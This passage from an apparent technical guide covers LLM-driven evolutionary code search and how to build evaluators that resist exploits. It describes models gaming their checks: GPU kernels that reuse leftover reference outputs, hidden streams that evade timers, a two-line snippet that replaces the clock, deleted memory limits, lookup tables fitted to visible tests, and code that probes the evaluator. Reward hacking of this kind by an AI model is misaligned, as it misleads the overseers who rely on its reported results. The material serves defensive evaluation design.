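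The median speed-up over PyTorch was 1.34 times across all tasks, but *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes gains of 10 to 100 times for common operations. Lange and colleagues reported 381 times for one of them, instance normalisation.

Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana first described the problem in the paper itself, crediting a Twitter user with helping to find it. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". In a later statement, which Halfacree reproduces, Sakana changed this to "in a number of cases" and added that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had made the evaluation and timing code more robust.

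Neither account explains the exploit step by step. Halfacree's original article mentions kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a pattern that would fit. The evaluator runs the PyTorch reference, which leaves the correct answer in GPU memory. The kernel then allocates memory for its output, receives the same block, and computes nothing. The evaluator reads the block and finds the correct answer. Such a kernel also runs very fast, so a search for speed will favour it.

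Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later put the real gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to a Nikkei Asia headline carried by Techmeme. That is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

In September, the company tested a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and reported an average speed-up of 3.13 times in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The average fell to 1.49 times when it excluded the close to 90 tasks with known flaws. These figures don't correct the February ones, because the September test used newer language models and the February figure was a median.

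Isolation would not have prevented these inflated speed-ups, because the tasks themselves were flawed. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The PyTorch version does the full multiplication, and a kernel that only scaled the rows ran 51 times faster. That kernel is correct, but its speed-up reflects the inefficient baseline more than the quality of the search. Another task passes the result of a slow calculation through a softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the softmax always returns 1 and the calculation before it has no effect. A kernel that hard-coded the 1 ran 124 times faster.

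Lange and colleagues also removed tasks whose outputs all lie within 0.01 of zero. If the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes such a task. Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several initial states and input configurations and measures running time in more than one way.

### How later benchmarks time GPU code

Timing is difficult on a GPU because the main processor puts work into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for it to finish. KernelBench placed a start mark and a stop mark in the main stream and measured the time between them. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes how a program can put its work into a second stream, which the timer doesn't measure. The measured time is then far too short, but the output is still correct because the evaluator waits for the GPU to finish before checking it.

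*CUDA-L1* solves this by making the main stream wait for all the others before the stop mark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) disables additional streams. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, accepts programs with several streams but doesn't fully rank them. The restrictions in *SOL-ExecBench* and *CANN Bench* may also penalise legitimate programs that use several streams to run faster.

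A program can also postpone its work until after the timer has stopped. It returns a placeholder object that computes the numbers only when the correctness check reads them. An evaluator that accepts only ordinary, fully computed arrays prevents this.

Evaluators usually run a kernel many times on the same input to average out timing noise, so a program can compute the answer once, store it, and return the stored copy on every later run. *SOL-ExecBench* copies the inputs between runs, which defeats a program that recognises an input by its memory address. A program that compares values could still recognise a copy, so new values are safer, and *CANN Bench* has an option to refresh the inputs. Programs can also exploit batch averages. If the evaluator times 15 calls together and divides by 15, a program can process all 15 inputs in one efficient launch and do nothing in the other calls. Timing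 each call separately, and checking its output before making the next, prevents this.

Running the candidate in a separate process would remove many of these problems, and both *SOL-ExecBench* and *CANN Bench* do this to isolate it from the rest of the evaluator. The timer is harder to separate because the start and stop marks have to be set in the process that runs the kernel, and for very short kernels the overhead of timing from outside would dominate the measurement. PyGPUBench therefore puts its timing logic in compiled C++, which is harder to tamper with from Python but still shares memory with the candidate. This protection depends on the assumption that a language model is unlikely to write the low-level attack needed to defeat it. That assumption becomes weaker as models get better at low-level code.

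*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids the conflict by timing a whole application. It installs the kernel in a working AI framework, and a separate process measures how long a language model takes to produce its first token and each later one. Work hidden in another stream either delays the tokens or makes them wrong, and a second separate process checks their accuracy. The drawback is that speedups are harder to detect. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the running time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total, which can easily be hidden by measurement noise.

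Checking results against the hardware's physical limits works even if the timer is unreliable. In an example from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so no correct kernel can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A faster result proves that something is wrong, but the check misses a kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds and is timed at 0.2. The lab found that new exploits kept appearing after it had fixed the known ones, and it recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

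### Overriding settings at run time

Some programs can't be reduced to one small function with a plain output. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) evolved the whole training program for a small language model, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on.

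The language model may edit any part of the training program, including the parts that determine the loss. For example, an edit could switch to easier validation text or replace the loss function with one that returns a small number. The environment therefore sets the critical values when the program runs, overriding whatever the program contains. It fixes the slices of data used for training and validation, fixes the length of the validation sequences, and supplies its own loss function. It also protects the masks that prevent the model being trained from using other documents or later words, which include the word it is supposed to predict.

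Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loss function also rules out real improvements to the loss calculation, and they suggest that future versions could check whether a new function is equivalent to the old one. Even with the overrides, the best of about 900 candidates reached the target in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 seconds for the record at the time.

Overriding protects only the listed values, and only if no later code changes them back. Jin and colleagues describe no safeguard for the clock, although the contest measures training time. Anyone who copies the design should start and stop the timer in a separate process, which is easy for a run of almost three minutes.

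### Scoped edits and full rewrites

Another defence is to limit what the language model can edit. Cheng and colleagues compared scoped edits, which replace particular passages in the editable region, with full rewrites of the file. They report that full rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and more subtle.

In Prism, a task that assigns AI models to GPUs, the language model did a full rewrite and deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and continued without any limit. In Cloudcast, which looks for cheap ways to send data between clouds, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path. A full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

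These two cases show that the exploits happen, but Cheng and colleagues support their claim about frequency with no counts for either kind of edit. The explanation is plausible, since a scoped edit can't delete a limit that lies outside the editable region. It also suggests that which code the model can change matters more than the size of the edit. If the evaluator had kept the memory limit in its own process, the rewrite of Prism could not have removed it.

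Scoped edits also need enforcement, as CacheCraft's unenforced markers showed. A reliable method is to take only the editable region from the model's reply and insert it into a stored copy of the fixed code, so that the fixed code never comes from the model's reply.

Restricting edits won't stop an exploit that fits inside the evolved function. In one task, programs had to spread the parts of a large model, called experts, across GPUs. One program balanced the load by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Cheng and colleagues stopped this with a check that requires at least one copy of every expert.

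They advise first removing from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve, then starting with scoped edits and moving to full rewrites only if the search needs more variety.

### Google's code checks

Google Cloud recommends five checks against exploits in AlphaEvolve. All of them take little enough compute to run on every candidate, but none separates the program from the evaluator.

The first parses the program and rejects it if it uses any of seven names: `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` and `setattr`. This catches the most direct ways of reaching into the evaluator. It misses the program at the start of this section, which uses none of them, and it also misses this one:

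```python
import time
time.perf_counter = lambda: 0.0
```

If the evaluator shares a process with the evolved code and calls `time.perf_counter()`, code that replaces this function with one that returns a constant makes every program appear to take zero seconds. A list of forbidden modules and functions may omit this function, and may also omit `open`, which reads files. A list of permitted ones is safer, though it may block useful code that the user did not anticipate.

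The second check compares the code outside the editable region with the original. It would have caught the edit to CacheCraft's fixed code and, if the limit was outside the editable region, the deleted limit in Prism. It misses changes made while the program runs. For example, the two lines above can be placed inside the editable region and replace the clock without altering any text outside it.

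Running the function twice on the same input catches programs that guess at random and occasionally get lucky. It can also expose accidental faults. Wafer, a start-up that works on AI-written kernels, found one such kernel that read past the end of its memory. Comparing repeated runs bit for bit revealed the fault, because the stray values it read changed from run to run. The check misses exploits that behave the same way every time. It also misses programs that store their first answer and return it again, unless the second run takes place in a new process. And it rejects legitimate randomised heuristics unless the evaluator supplies the seed.

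Google Cloud's fourth check treats a run that ends within microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer. A program can evade it by adding a delay after looking up the answer. The check also raises false alarms, since a single call to Best Fit is one subtraction and should take microseconds. A threshold based on the least work the task requires, like the limit for matrix multiplication, raises fewer false alarms.

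The last recommendation is to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. This makes it harder for the model to write code aimed at a particular weakness. Public scoring code does attract such attempts. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, found several exploits that got past the checks in open GPU competitions, from manipulated timers to physically impossible scores. But a search can find a weakness without seeing the code, because programs that benefit from the weakness score higher. CacheCraft's missing slice, for example, was an ordinary coding slip that happened to score well. The candidate program can also open and read the hidden file unless file permissions prevent it.

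Hiding the scorer also gives the search less information. Cheng and colleagues found that vague prompts were a main cause of failed programs, and that stating the evaluation criteria and constraints clearly helped to prevent exploits. In one of their scheduling tasks, they varied how much feedback the model received. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model saw only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it saw details of the five worst cases, but by only 10.2% when it saw a full breakdown of every case. The experiment didn't vary access to the scoring code, so it only roughly indicates how much hiding the scorer would hurt the search. A sensible compromise is to tell the model every rule that a valid answer must follow, and to report which rule a failed program broke, while keeping the scoring code, the seeds and the reference answers out of reach of both the model and the programs it writes.

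## Choosing test instances, and how many are enough

The winner's score can be too high even when the evaluator rejects every invalid packing and no candidate program can alter the scoring code. The search picked the program that did best on one sample of instances, and part of that success is luck. This excess is the gap S − D, and its size depends mainly on how many instances the user has and how often their scores influence a decision.

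### Three sets and what spoils them

The instances can be split into three sets, each with a single purpose. The search set is for guiding the search, the selection set is for picking the winner from a short list of finalists after the search has stopped, and the final test set is for measuring only that winner, one time.

Scores on the search set stop being fair estimates after the first round, because later programs descend from those that did well on it. This matters only if someone reports those scores as results. The selection set loses its value when its scores influence the search. A user who dislikes the selection scores, rewrites the prompt and starts again turns it into a second search set, even though the search itself never used its instances. Any decision made after looking at the final test scores compromises the test set in the same way. If a user runs ten searches, tests all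 ten winners and reports the best score, that score is the highest of ten, not a fair estimate of the program's performance.

Telling a model what the final test contains can spoil the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three language models optimised GPU programs in a loop that kept an edit only if it scored better on known configurations. The evaluator held back one further configuration and scored it once, at the end. The failures the paper lists include code that enumerates the held-out configuration when the model has been told what it is. None of the models was instructed to game the test.

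Near-copies placed in different sets also leak information. Two item sequences cut from the same day's log closely resemble each other, so both should go into the same set.

Many searches skip the selection set and return the program with the best search score, as FunSearch does. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) compared this with choosing the winner on separate instances, in a search that rewrote formal descriptions of combinatorial problems so that a solver would finish sooner. Using separate instances gave a larger speed-up on the test instances for every search strategy, though the study covered only eight problems, one language model and one solver. The extra step adds little compute. Running ten finalists on 100 instances takes 1,000 program runs, compared with 20,000 for a search that scores 1,000 candidates on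 20 instances.

### Fixed seeds

Users often generate instances with a random number generator, whose seed determines which instances it produces. Fixing the seeds, as Google Cloud recommends, makes scores comparable, because no program can beat its parent just by drawing easier instances. But fixed seeds also give a fixed sample, which the search can overfit. If seeds 1 to 20 happen to produce few small items, rules that waste small gaps will look good in every round.

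A program that makes random choices can also score well by luck. Suppose a candidate contains the line `rng = random.Random(17)`. Changing 17 to 23 leaves the method the same but changes its random choices, and the search will keep the edit if those choices happen to score well. The evaluator should set the seed itself and score such programs under several seeds.

Drawing new search instances every round would stop the search from fitting a fixed list. But the evaluator would also have to rescore old programs each round, or a program scored on easy instances in round 3 would keep its high score for the rest of the run. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested redrawing in a loop where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Redrawing did not increase the final gain, but the test covered only one setting with three runs. It is simpler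 to keep the search seeds fixed and generate the final test from unused seeds.

### How much picking the best inflates a score

Suppose K equally good programs are each scored on n instances, and a program's score varies between instances with standard deviation s. Its average score then differs from its true quality by a random error with standard deviation σ = s/√n. Since the programs are equally good, the one with the most favourable error ranks first.

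Call the errors Z₁ to Z_K and the largest of them M, and write E[·] for an average over many repetitions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then for any positive number t

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ E[e^(tZ₁)] + … + E[e^(tZ_K)] = K·e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because M is one of the errors and every term in the sum is positive. The last step is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

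E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, and with that value

inflation ≤ s·√(2 ln K / n).

Suppose s is 1 percentage point of excess bins and the search tries 1,000 programs. With five instances, about as many as EoH used for its packing rules, the limit is 1.7 points. With 100 instances it is 0.37 points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1,400. The table gives the limit in percentage points for other cases.

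| Instances | 10 programs | 1,000 programs | 1,000,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.66 | 2.35 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 1,400 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The number of test instances matters much more than the number of programs. Going from a thousand programs to a million raises the limit by only 41%, and doubling the number of instances cancels that increase.

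For independent errors, the limit is somewhat higher than the actual inflation. The largest of 1,000 normal errors averages 3.24σ, while the formula gives a limit of 3.72σ, so the actual inflation with five instances is about 1.45 points. The difference is larger for small K. Hu and Tang report an average of 1.03σ for four candidates, while the formula gives 1.67σ.

Real candidates differ in quality, so luck has less effect on which one wins. If their true quality has spread q, the model that Hu and Tang use gives an inflation of σ²/√(q² + σ²) times the average largest draw, which is 3.24 for 1,000 programs. With five instances and q = 1 point, the inflation is 0.59 points, and the winner's true quality is 2.96 points above the average candidate's. A search can therefore still find a good program using a noisy score. Late in a search, however, most candidates are small variations on the same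 good parent, so their true quality hardly differs and luck accounts for most of any further gain.

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) attributes a reversal in its results to this kind of selection. It compared candidates from language models with candidates from brute-force search, choosing them by a quick score after one epoch of neural-network training (one pass through the data) and judging them after 20. In one setting, brute-force search had the highest average quick score of the five candidate sources and the lowest average final result. The paper argues that the language models avoided this problem because they proposed only 10 to 270 candidates, while brute-force search took the best of thousands. By the formula, though, going from 270 candidates to 5,000 raises the inflation by only 23%, so the number of candidates probably explains only part of the reversal. A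 small random draw from the brute-force pool would help test the explanation, but the authors say they did not run this control.

### Shared instances and paired comparisons

All programs run on the same instances, so two programs can be compared by their difference on each instance, and the spread of these differences is often much smaller than s. Suppose Best Fit has an excess of 3%, 5% and 7% on three sequences, and a candidate has 2.1%, 3.9% and 6.0%. The candidate leads by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 points. These leads vary by only about 0.1 points, so the average lead of one point stands out clearly, although it would look like noise against the two-point spread in each program's own results. A hard sequence raises the excess of both programs, and taking the difference removes that shared part.

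When all programs run on the same instances, luck that raises or lowers their scores equally doesn't affect which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between two programs' scores across instances, the formula applies with s√(1 − ρ) in place of s. At ρ = 0.9, the limit for 1,000 programs on five instances falls from 1.7 points to 0.53, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 140 instances instead of 1,400. To estimate s√(1 − ρ), a user can run two typical candidates on the same 50 or so instances, take the standard deviation of the differences between their scores, and divide it by √2.

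Testing every candidate on the same instances can reduce the inflation in the winner's score only modestly. In the experiments by Hu and Tang, between 44% and 60% of the error variance in a candidate's measured lead was specific to that candidate, so sharing the rest cuts the inflation by only a quarter to a third. The winner's raw score still includes the shared luck, which averages out over many samples of instances but can be large in any one of them. A result is therefore more reliable as a gain over Best Fit on the same instances than as a percentage alone.

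### Why feedback breaks the formula

The derivation assumes the K programs were fixed before any were scored. An evolutionary search writes each program in response to earlier scores, which can inflate the result far more.

Suppose a packing rule has 100 optional tweaks, none of which affects its average quality. On one search set, luck makes each tweak appear to help or hurt, with a spread of 0.1 points. The search tests each tweak separately, then combines the 50 or so that appeared to help. Each of those appears to add 0.08 points on average, so if their effects add up, the combined program appears 4 points better than the original on the search set, even though it is no better on fresh instances.

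The search needed only 102 evaluations for this. For 102 programs fixed in advance, each with 50 tweaks, the formula would have limited the inflation to 2.2 points. But the search used the early scores to choose which of 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations to build, so 102 is far too small a value for K.

Choosing the final program on a separate selection set restores the simple case. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) proves that when the choice is among N finished programs, using m instances that played no part in the search, the selection error grows only as √(log N / m), regardless of program length or how many programs the search tried. If the choice reused the search instances, the guarantee would have to cover every program the model could have written.

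### Gaps that researchers have measured

This problem appeared in automatic program repair before language models. The early tools edited faulty code until it passed its tests. In 2015 Smith and colleagues checked such repairs against a second, independent set of tests. Many repairs that had passed all the tool's tests failed some of the new ones, and some broke functions that had worked before.

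The gap between gains on the search data and on held-out data can also be small. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) evolved complete machine-learning programs and compared each winner with the first valid program of its run. Over 611 comparisons, the median gain was 3.21 points on the data that guided the search and 2.95 on held-out data. The winner beat the first valid program in 609 comparisons on the search data and in 586 on the held-out data.

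Hu and Tang found much larger gaps with small search sets. In their planned main experiment, the final score after a search on 16 items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items, compared with 1 to 5 points higher after a search on 256 items. They also tested GEPA, an evolutionary optimiser for prompts and programs, on TREC, which classifies questions by type, and Banking77, which classifies bank customers' requests. The table shows GEPA's results in percentage points.

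| Task and starting point | Items in search set | Gain by the search score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple start | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC, strong start | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| TREC, strong start | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77, strong start | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Banking77, strong start | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

When the search began from a strong starting point and had little room to improve, nearly all of the reported gain on 16 items was illusory. These searches evolved instructions, not code, so the figures may not apply to packing rules.

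A larger search set made the score more accurate but did not reliably improve the result. In the main experiment, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's held-out gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but did not detectably improve results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With GEPA, the larger set made no clear difference, partly because scoring on 256 items used up the budget. After 1,000 scoring calls, that run had found only three candidates. A user with limited computing time can therefore search on a small set, as long as the reported result comes from a different one.

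A similar gap appears on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, for agents that search for good models. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Toledo et al. (2025) in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure overstates what better selection could achieve, because choosing the best of many submissions by test score also favors those that scored well by luck.

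The AIRA2 agent uses all three sets. It trains on 80% of the labelled data, uses 10% to guide the search and picks the winner on the last 10%. The agents never see the labels of the two smaller parts. In a comparison version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. That version beat on average 57% of the human contestants after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. With fixed sets and hidden labels, AIRA2 beat 72% and 76%.

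Earlier work had attributed such stagnation to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to noisy evaluation, because with fixed sets it hardly mattered whether they picked the winner on the search set or on the unseen selection set. The arithmetic above suggests one reason why self-chosen data did so badly. When each program has its own validation data, an easy or hard sample no longer affects all programs alike, so the full spread s counts. The team also saw bugs in the agents' evaluation code that gave perfect scores on any data, which is an E − S error and not overfitting. But the comparison changed who split the data, who computed the score and who could see the labels all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A tenth of a Kaggle data set is also usually hundreds or thousands of examples, so the result doesn't rule out severe overfitting on a search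 set of five sequences.

### One fresh test, or a protected old one

The most dependable remedy is to test the winner on fresh instances after its code is frozen. This assumes only that the instances come from the right distribution and that nobody changes the program afterwards. Because only one program is tested, there is no selection and its score is right on average. The 95% margin of error for its paired gain is about 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the gain across the n instances. If s is 1 point, 100 instances measure the gain to within 0.2 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a 16-item search and took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points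 takes a few hundred items.

Generating synthetic sequences takes only computing time, but a warehouse may have just 200 days of real orders on which to test several searches. Some methods allow limited reuse of the same instances by restricting how much information about the test set can reach the final program.

A limit on program length does this, because a short program has little room for details of particular instances. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a bound that holds even with feedback. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and the result must be one of N programs on a list fixed in advance. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the score of every program on the list is within

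√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its true value. The list can simply contain every program up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of V tokens and at most B tokens per program, N is at most V^(B+1). This covers anything the search could have produced, but the price is high. For programs of up to 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 100 instances and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4, which says nothing about scores that lie between 0 and 1. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 230,000 instances.

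Bertran and colleagues call the length bound loose and offer a practical test. One model summarises the winning strategy in a short prompt, and a fresh model with no access to the validation data rebuilds the strategy from it. In their machine-learning tasks, prompts of 32 tokens were enough to match the original within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. They then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of the 102 results, 38 were clearly overfitted. Rebuilding from 128 tokens failed for all 38 and for 6 of the other 64. A similar test should work for packing rules. If a rule rebuilt from a two-sentence description loses the original's lead on the search set, the lead probably came from constants fitted to those instances, although some good rules need exact constants.

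The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for competition leaderboards, limits feedback instead. Contestants submit repeatedly against the same hidden data, but they see a new, rounded score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Submissions that fall short reveal very little, so contestants can't use small changes in the score to work out the hidden answers.

Bertran and colleagues reduce the reply to a single bit, improved or not improved. After T submissions, at most C(T − 1, j − 1) different sequences of replies can have led to the j-th improvement, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This number replaces N in the bound. For 50 submissions and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On five classification tasks with 5,000 to 50,000 examples each, the actual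 gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The agents found models at least as good as when they received full scores.

A typical program search is too long and its test set too small for this guarantee to be useful. With 1,000 submissions, 20 improvements and 100 instances, the error bound is about 70 points on a 100-point scale. One-bit replies also cannot rank an archive of programs. A user could, however, guide the search with full scores on the search set and use a Ladder on the selection set only to decide when to stop. Parallel runs against the same set need more instances, because each separate search amounts to another account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ examples when a participant holds M accounts.

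The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, compares each program's score on the search set with its score on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the user sees only the search score and learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. Otherwise, the user sees the held-out score with random noise added. With a threshold of 2 points, a program that scores 82 on the search set and 81.5 on the held-out set is reported as 82, while one that scores 82 and 75 is reported as roughly 75. The method can check a great many programs as long as few of them turn out to be overfitted, because each one that does uses up part of a fixed budget.

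Both the Ladder and the reusable holdout require the test instances to be independent draws from one distribution, accessed only through the method itself. With a few hundred instances, their guarantees are usually too weak to replace a test on fresh instances.

### The split in "Can't Be Late"

A study of cloud scheduling shows how an unclear split leaves a result open to doubt. Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot machines here, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. Every interruption adds set-up time. The task, from the 2024 paper *Can't Be Late*, is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. That paper's rule, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady pace and uses a normal-price machine when the job is behind and no spot machine is available. The test instances are traces, which record when spot machines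 were available.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 400 iterations of OpenEvolve to evolve a rule that saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average and up to 16.7% more on a single trace. Their later paper, *Let the Barbarians In*, used 100 iterations of GEPA and reported 6% on average and up to 35% on a single trace, though a summary table in that paper still gives an average of 7% and a maximum of 16%. The evolved rules wait until spot machines are steadily available, whereas Uniform Progress takes every spot machine it can get.

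To guard against overfitting, the search used a sample of only 30% of the traces for each configuration. Both papers report results on "the full evaluation set", which most naturally reads as including this 30%. An appendix to the later paper describes a split of 30% for training and 70% for testing, but for a different experiment. Neither paper explicitly states whether the traces used for the headline results overlap with those used in the search.

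An overlap would blend two different results. Suppose a rule gains 10% on the traces it was evolved on and 4% on the others. The average over the full set is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%.

A reader would expect a gain of nearly 6% on new traces but get 4%. For the reported 6% to come entirely from the traces the search had seen, the gain on those would have to be 20%, so an overlap could exaggerate the result but is unlikely to account for all of it. Publishing the average for the unseen 70% separately would show how much, if at all, the result was exaggerated.

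The 6% is also the best result from six combinations, since Cheng and colleagues tried three search frameworks with two language models each. The winning combination's average cost over three runs was 95.7, against 101.7 for Uniform Progress. GEPA with the other model reached 99.1, and the remaining four combinations did worse than Uniform Progress, with costs from 105.0 to 112.7. The winner's cost varied by only about 0.5 from run to run, so luck between runs does not explain its lead. But someone who ran just one of the six combinations would probably have found a worse rule than the published one.

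### Diverse instances, short programs and showing less

Cheng and colleagues advise users to test on diverse instances that include edge cases, keep a separate validation set, and penalise long code so that programs don't hard-code answers. Their evidence for using diverse instances is weaker than their advice implies. They write that evaluating on a single pattern of spot availability hurt results on unseen workloads, citing an appendix experiment that compares training on 3% of the training traces with training on all of them. But the cost curves they report there have similar shapes in both cases, with the three methods in the same order.

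Diverse instances are still sensible because a search can't learn to handle a kind of input that never affects a score, such as the 4, 4, 2 sequences in the warehouse example. The final test set, however, should match the real mix of inputs, so that its average score estimates performance in actual use. Deliberately hard instances belong in a separate test with its own score.

The evidence for penalising length is mixed. On a task with noisy network measurements, OpenEvolve's program had 174 lines and GEPA's had 868, and Cheng and colleagues report that the shorter one generalised better. The programs came from different frameworks, though, so length may not be the cause. On problems that needed three or more techniques, GEPA did better with the model that wrote longer programs. A cautious rule is to prefer the shorter program only when luck could explain the difference in scores. If the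 formula allows an inflation of 0.4 points, this rule chooses a 20-line program over a 200-line program that scores 0.2 points higher.

Georgiev and colleagues, who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the advice on diversity. When they wanted a readable program that works for every problem size n, they got better generalisation by giving the system less data, which they call "less is more". They showed the system earlier solutions only for small values of n. In one of the problems they cite, which concerns sets of points in finite fields, the evaluator still scored every program on many large values of n and averaged the results. The team also reports better results from training on a family of related problems at once.

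The two pieces of advice are compatible because one concerns what the evaluator tests and the other what the model sees. A likely explanation for the finding is that solutions for large n contain many irregular details to copy, while solutions for small n mostly show the pattern. The finding comes from the team's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the scheduling experiment that varied the amount of feedback, where showing the model the five worst cases worked better than showing it every case. Until someone tests the two effects separately, a reasonable default is to score programs on many varied instances and show the model only a few.

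## Finding exploits while the search is running

Testing on fresh instances shows how much of a program's score was luck, but an exploit usually scores as well on them as on the old ones. Gates and isolation block the faults that a user has foreseen. Other faults are discovered only during a run, and because the search keeps generating new programs from the highest-scoring ones, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices.

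### How one exploit takes over the archive

Suppose an archive holds 99 valid programs that score 70 and one exploit that scores 95.6, and the search draws each parent with a weight of exp(score/5). Relative to a valid program, the exploit has a weight of

exp((95.6 − 70)/5) = exp(5.12) ≈ 167.

The search therefore picks it with probability 167/(167 + 99), or about 63%.

Most edits don't touch the line that contains the trick, so an exploit's offspring usually inherit it. If they always do, and each one replaces a valid program, the search picks an exploit 77% of the time once the archive holds two exploits, and 95% once it holds ten. The archive goes from one exploit to ten in only about 11 rounds on average.

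The search then rarely builds on real improvements. Suppose an edit produces a valid program that scores 72. Among 99 programs that score 70, the search would pick it as a parent about once in 67 draws. With ten exploits in the archive, the search would pick it about once in 1,200.

Rules that use only the ranking of programs have the same weakness. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) takes its population settings from OpenEvolve. Each of five islands keeps at most five programs and draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth, which is a single program. An exploit that ranks first on its island would be the parent of 70% of the next programs there, whether it leads by 25 points or 0.001. Every 50 programs, each island also copies its top scorers to its neighbours, so an exploit could reach all five islands after two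 exchanges.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that was writing a C compiler and always built on the highest-scoring program. One program was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the genuine compiler.

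### Warning signs

In most AlphaEvolve runs, the best score rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a large jump late in a run is a reason to inspect the program for an exploit. The jump may also be a real discovery, so it should not be rejected automatically.

A score exactly at a known ceiling is more suspicious, as with CacheCraft's 95.6. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the code that controls a coding agent, scoring it on whether the agent's programs worked and resisted attack. One variant got a perfect score on every measure across 30 tasks, where the original code had a combined score of 46.7. The team read the records of the variant's runs and found that its programs were not secure.

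Sometimes the user can calculate an upper bound on the score before the run. For 26 circles packed in a unit square, the areas πr² add up to at most 1, so the squared radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii, which is the score, is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran this task with no check for exploits, the top recorded score exceeded 10¹⁰. Rejecting scores above 2.877 would catch such a program but miss an exploit that scores below the bound, such as 2.64.

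A score ceiling based on experience is riskier. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) used the data-transfer task Cloudcast, on which the best genuine programs scored about 0.01. By reading the code, the team found programs that searched the call stack for the evaluator, tested several answers with it and kept the best. These exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the team discarded every program above that score. Such a filter misses weaker exploits and would also discard a real breakthrough. Because the team applied it after the run, it could not recover the rounds that the search had spent on exploits.

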